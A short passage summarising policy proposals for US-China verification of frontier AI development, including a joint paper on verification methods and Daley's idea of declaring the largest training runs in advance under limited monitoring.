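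On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars. They discuss checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say that practical arrangements will need more testing and both governments' involvement.

Daley examines a smaller bargain that might suit unequal powers better. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and allow limited monitoring of them, but both could keep building stronger models. The deal would therefore not require China to accept permanent second place or the United States to stop. A high threshold for declaring runs would also suit existing monitoring tools, since very large runs are hard to hide from satellites. The leader would still give its rival useful warning, so Daley expects the deal to appeal only while neither side is sure that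 a temporary lead would become a lasting one.
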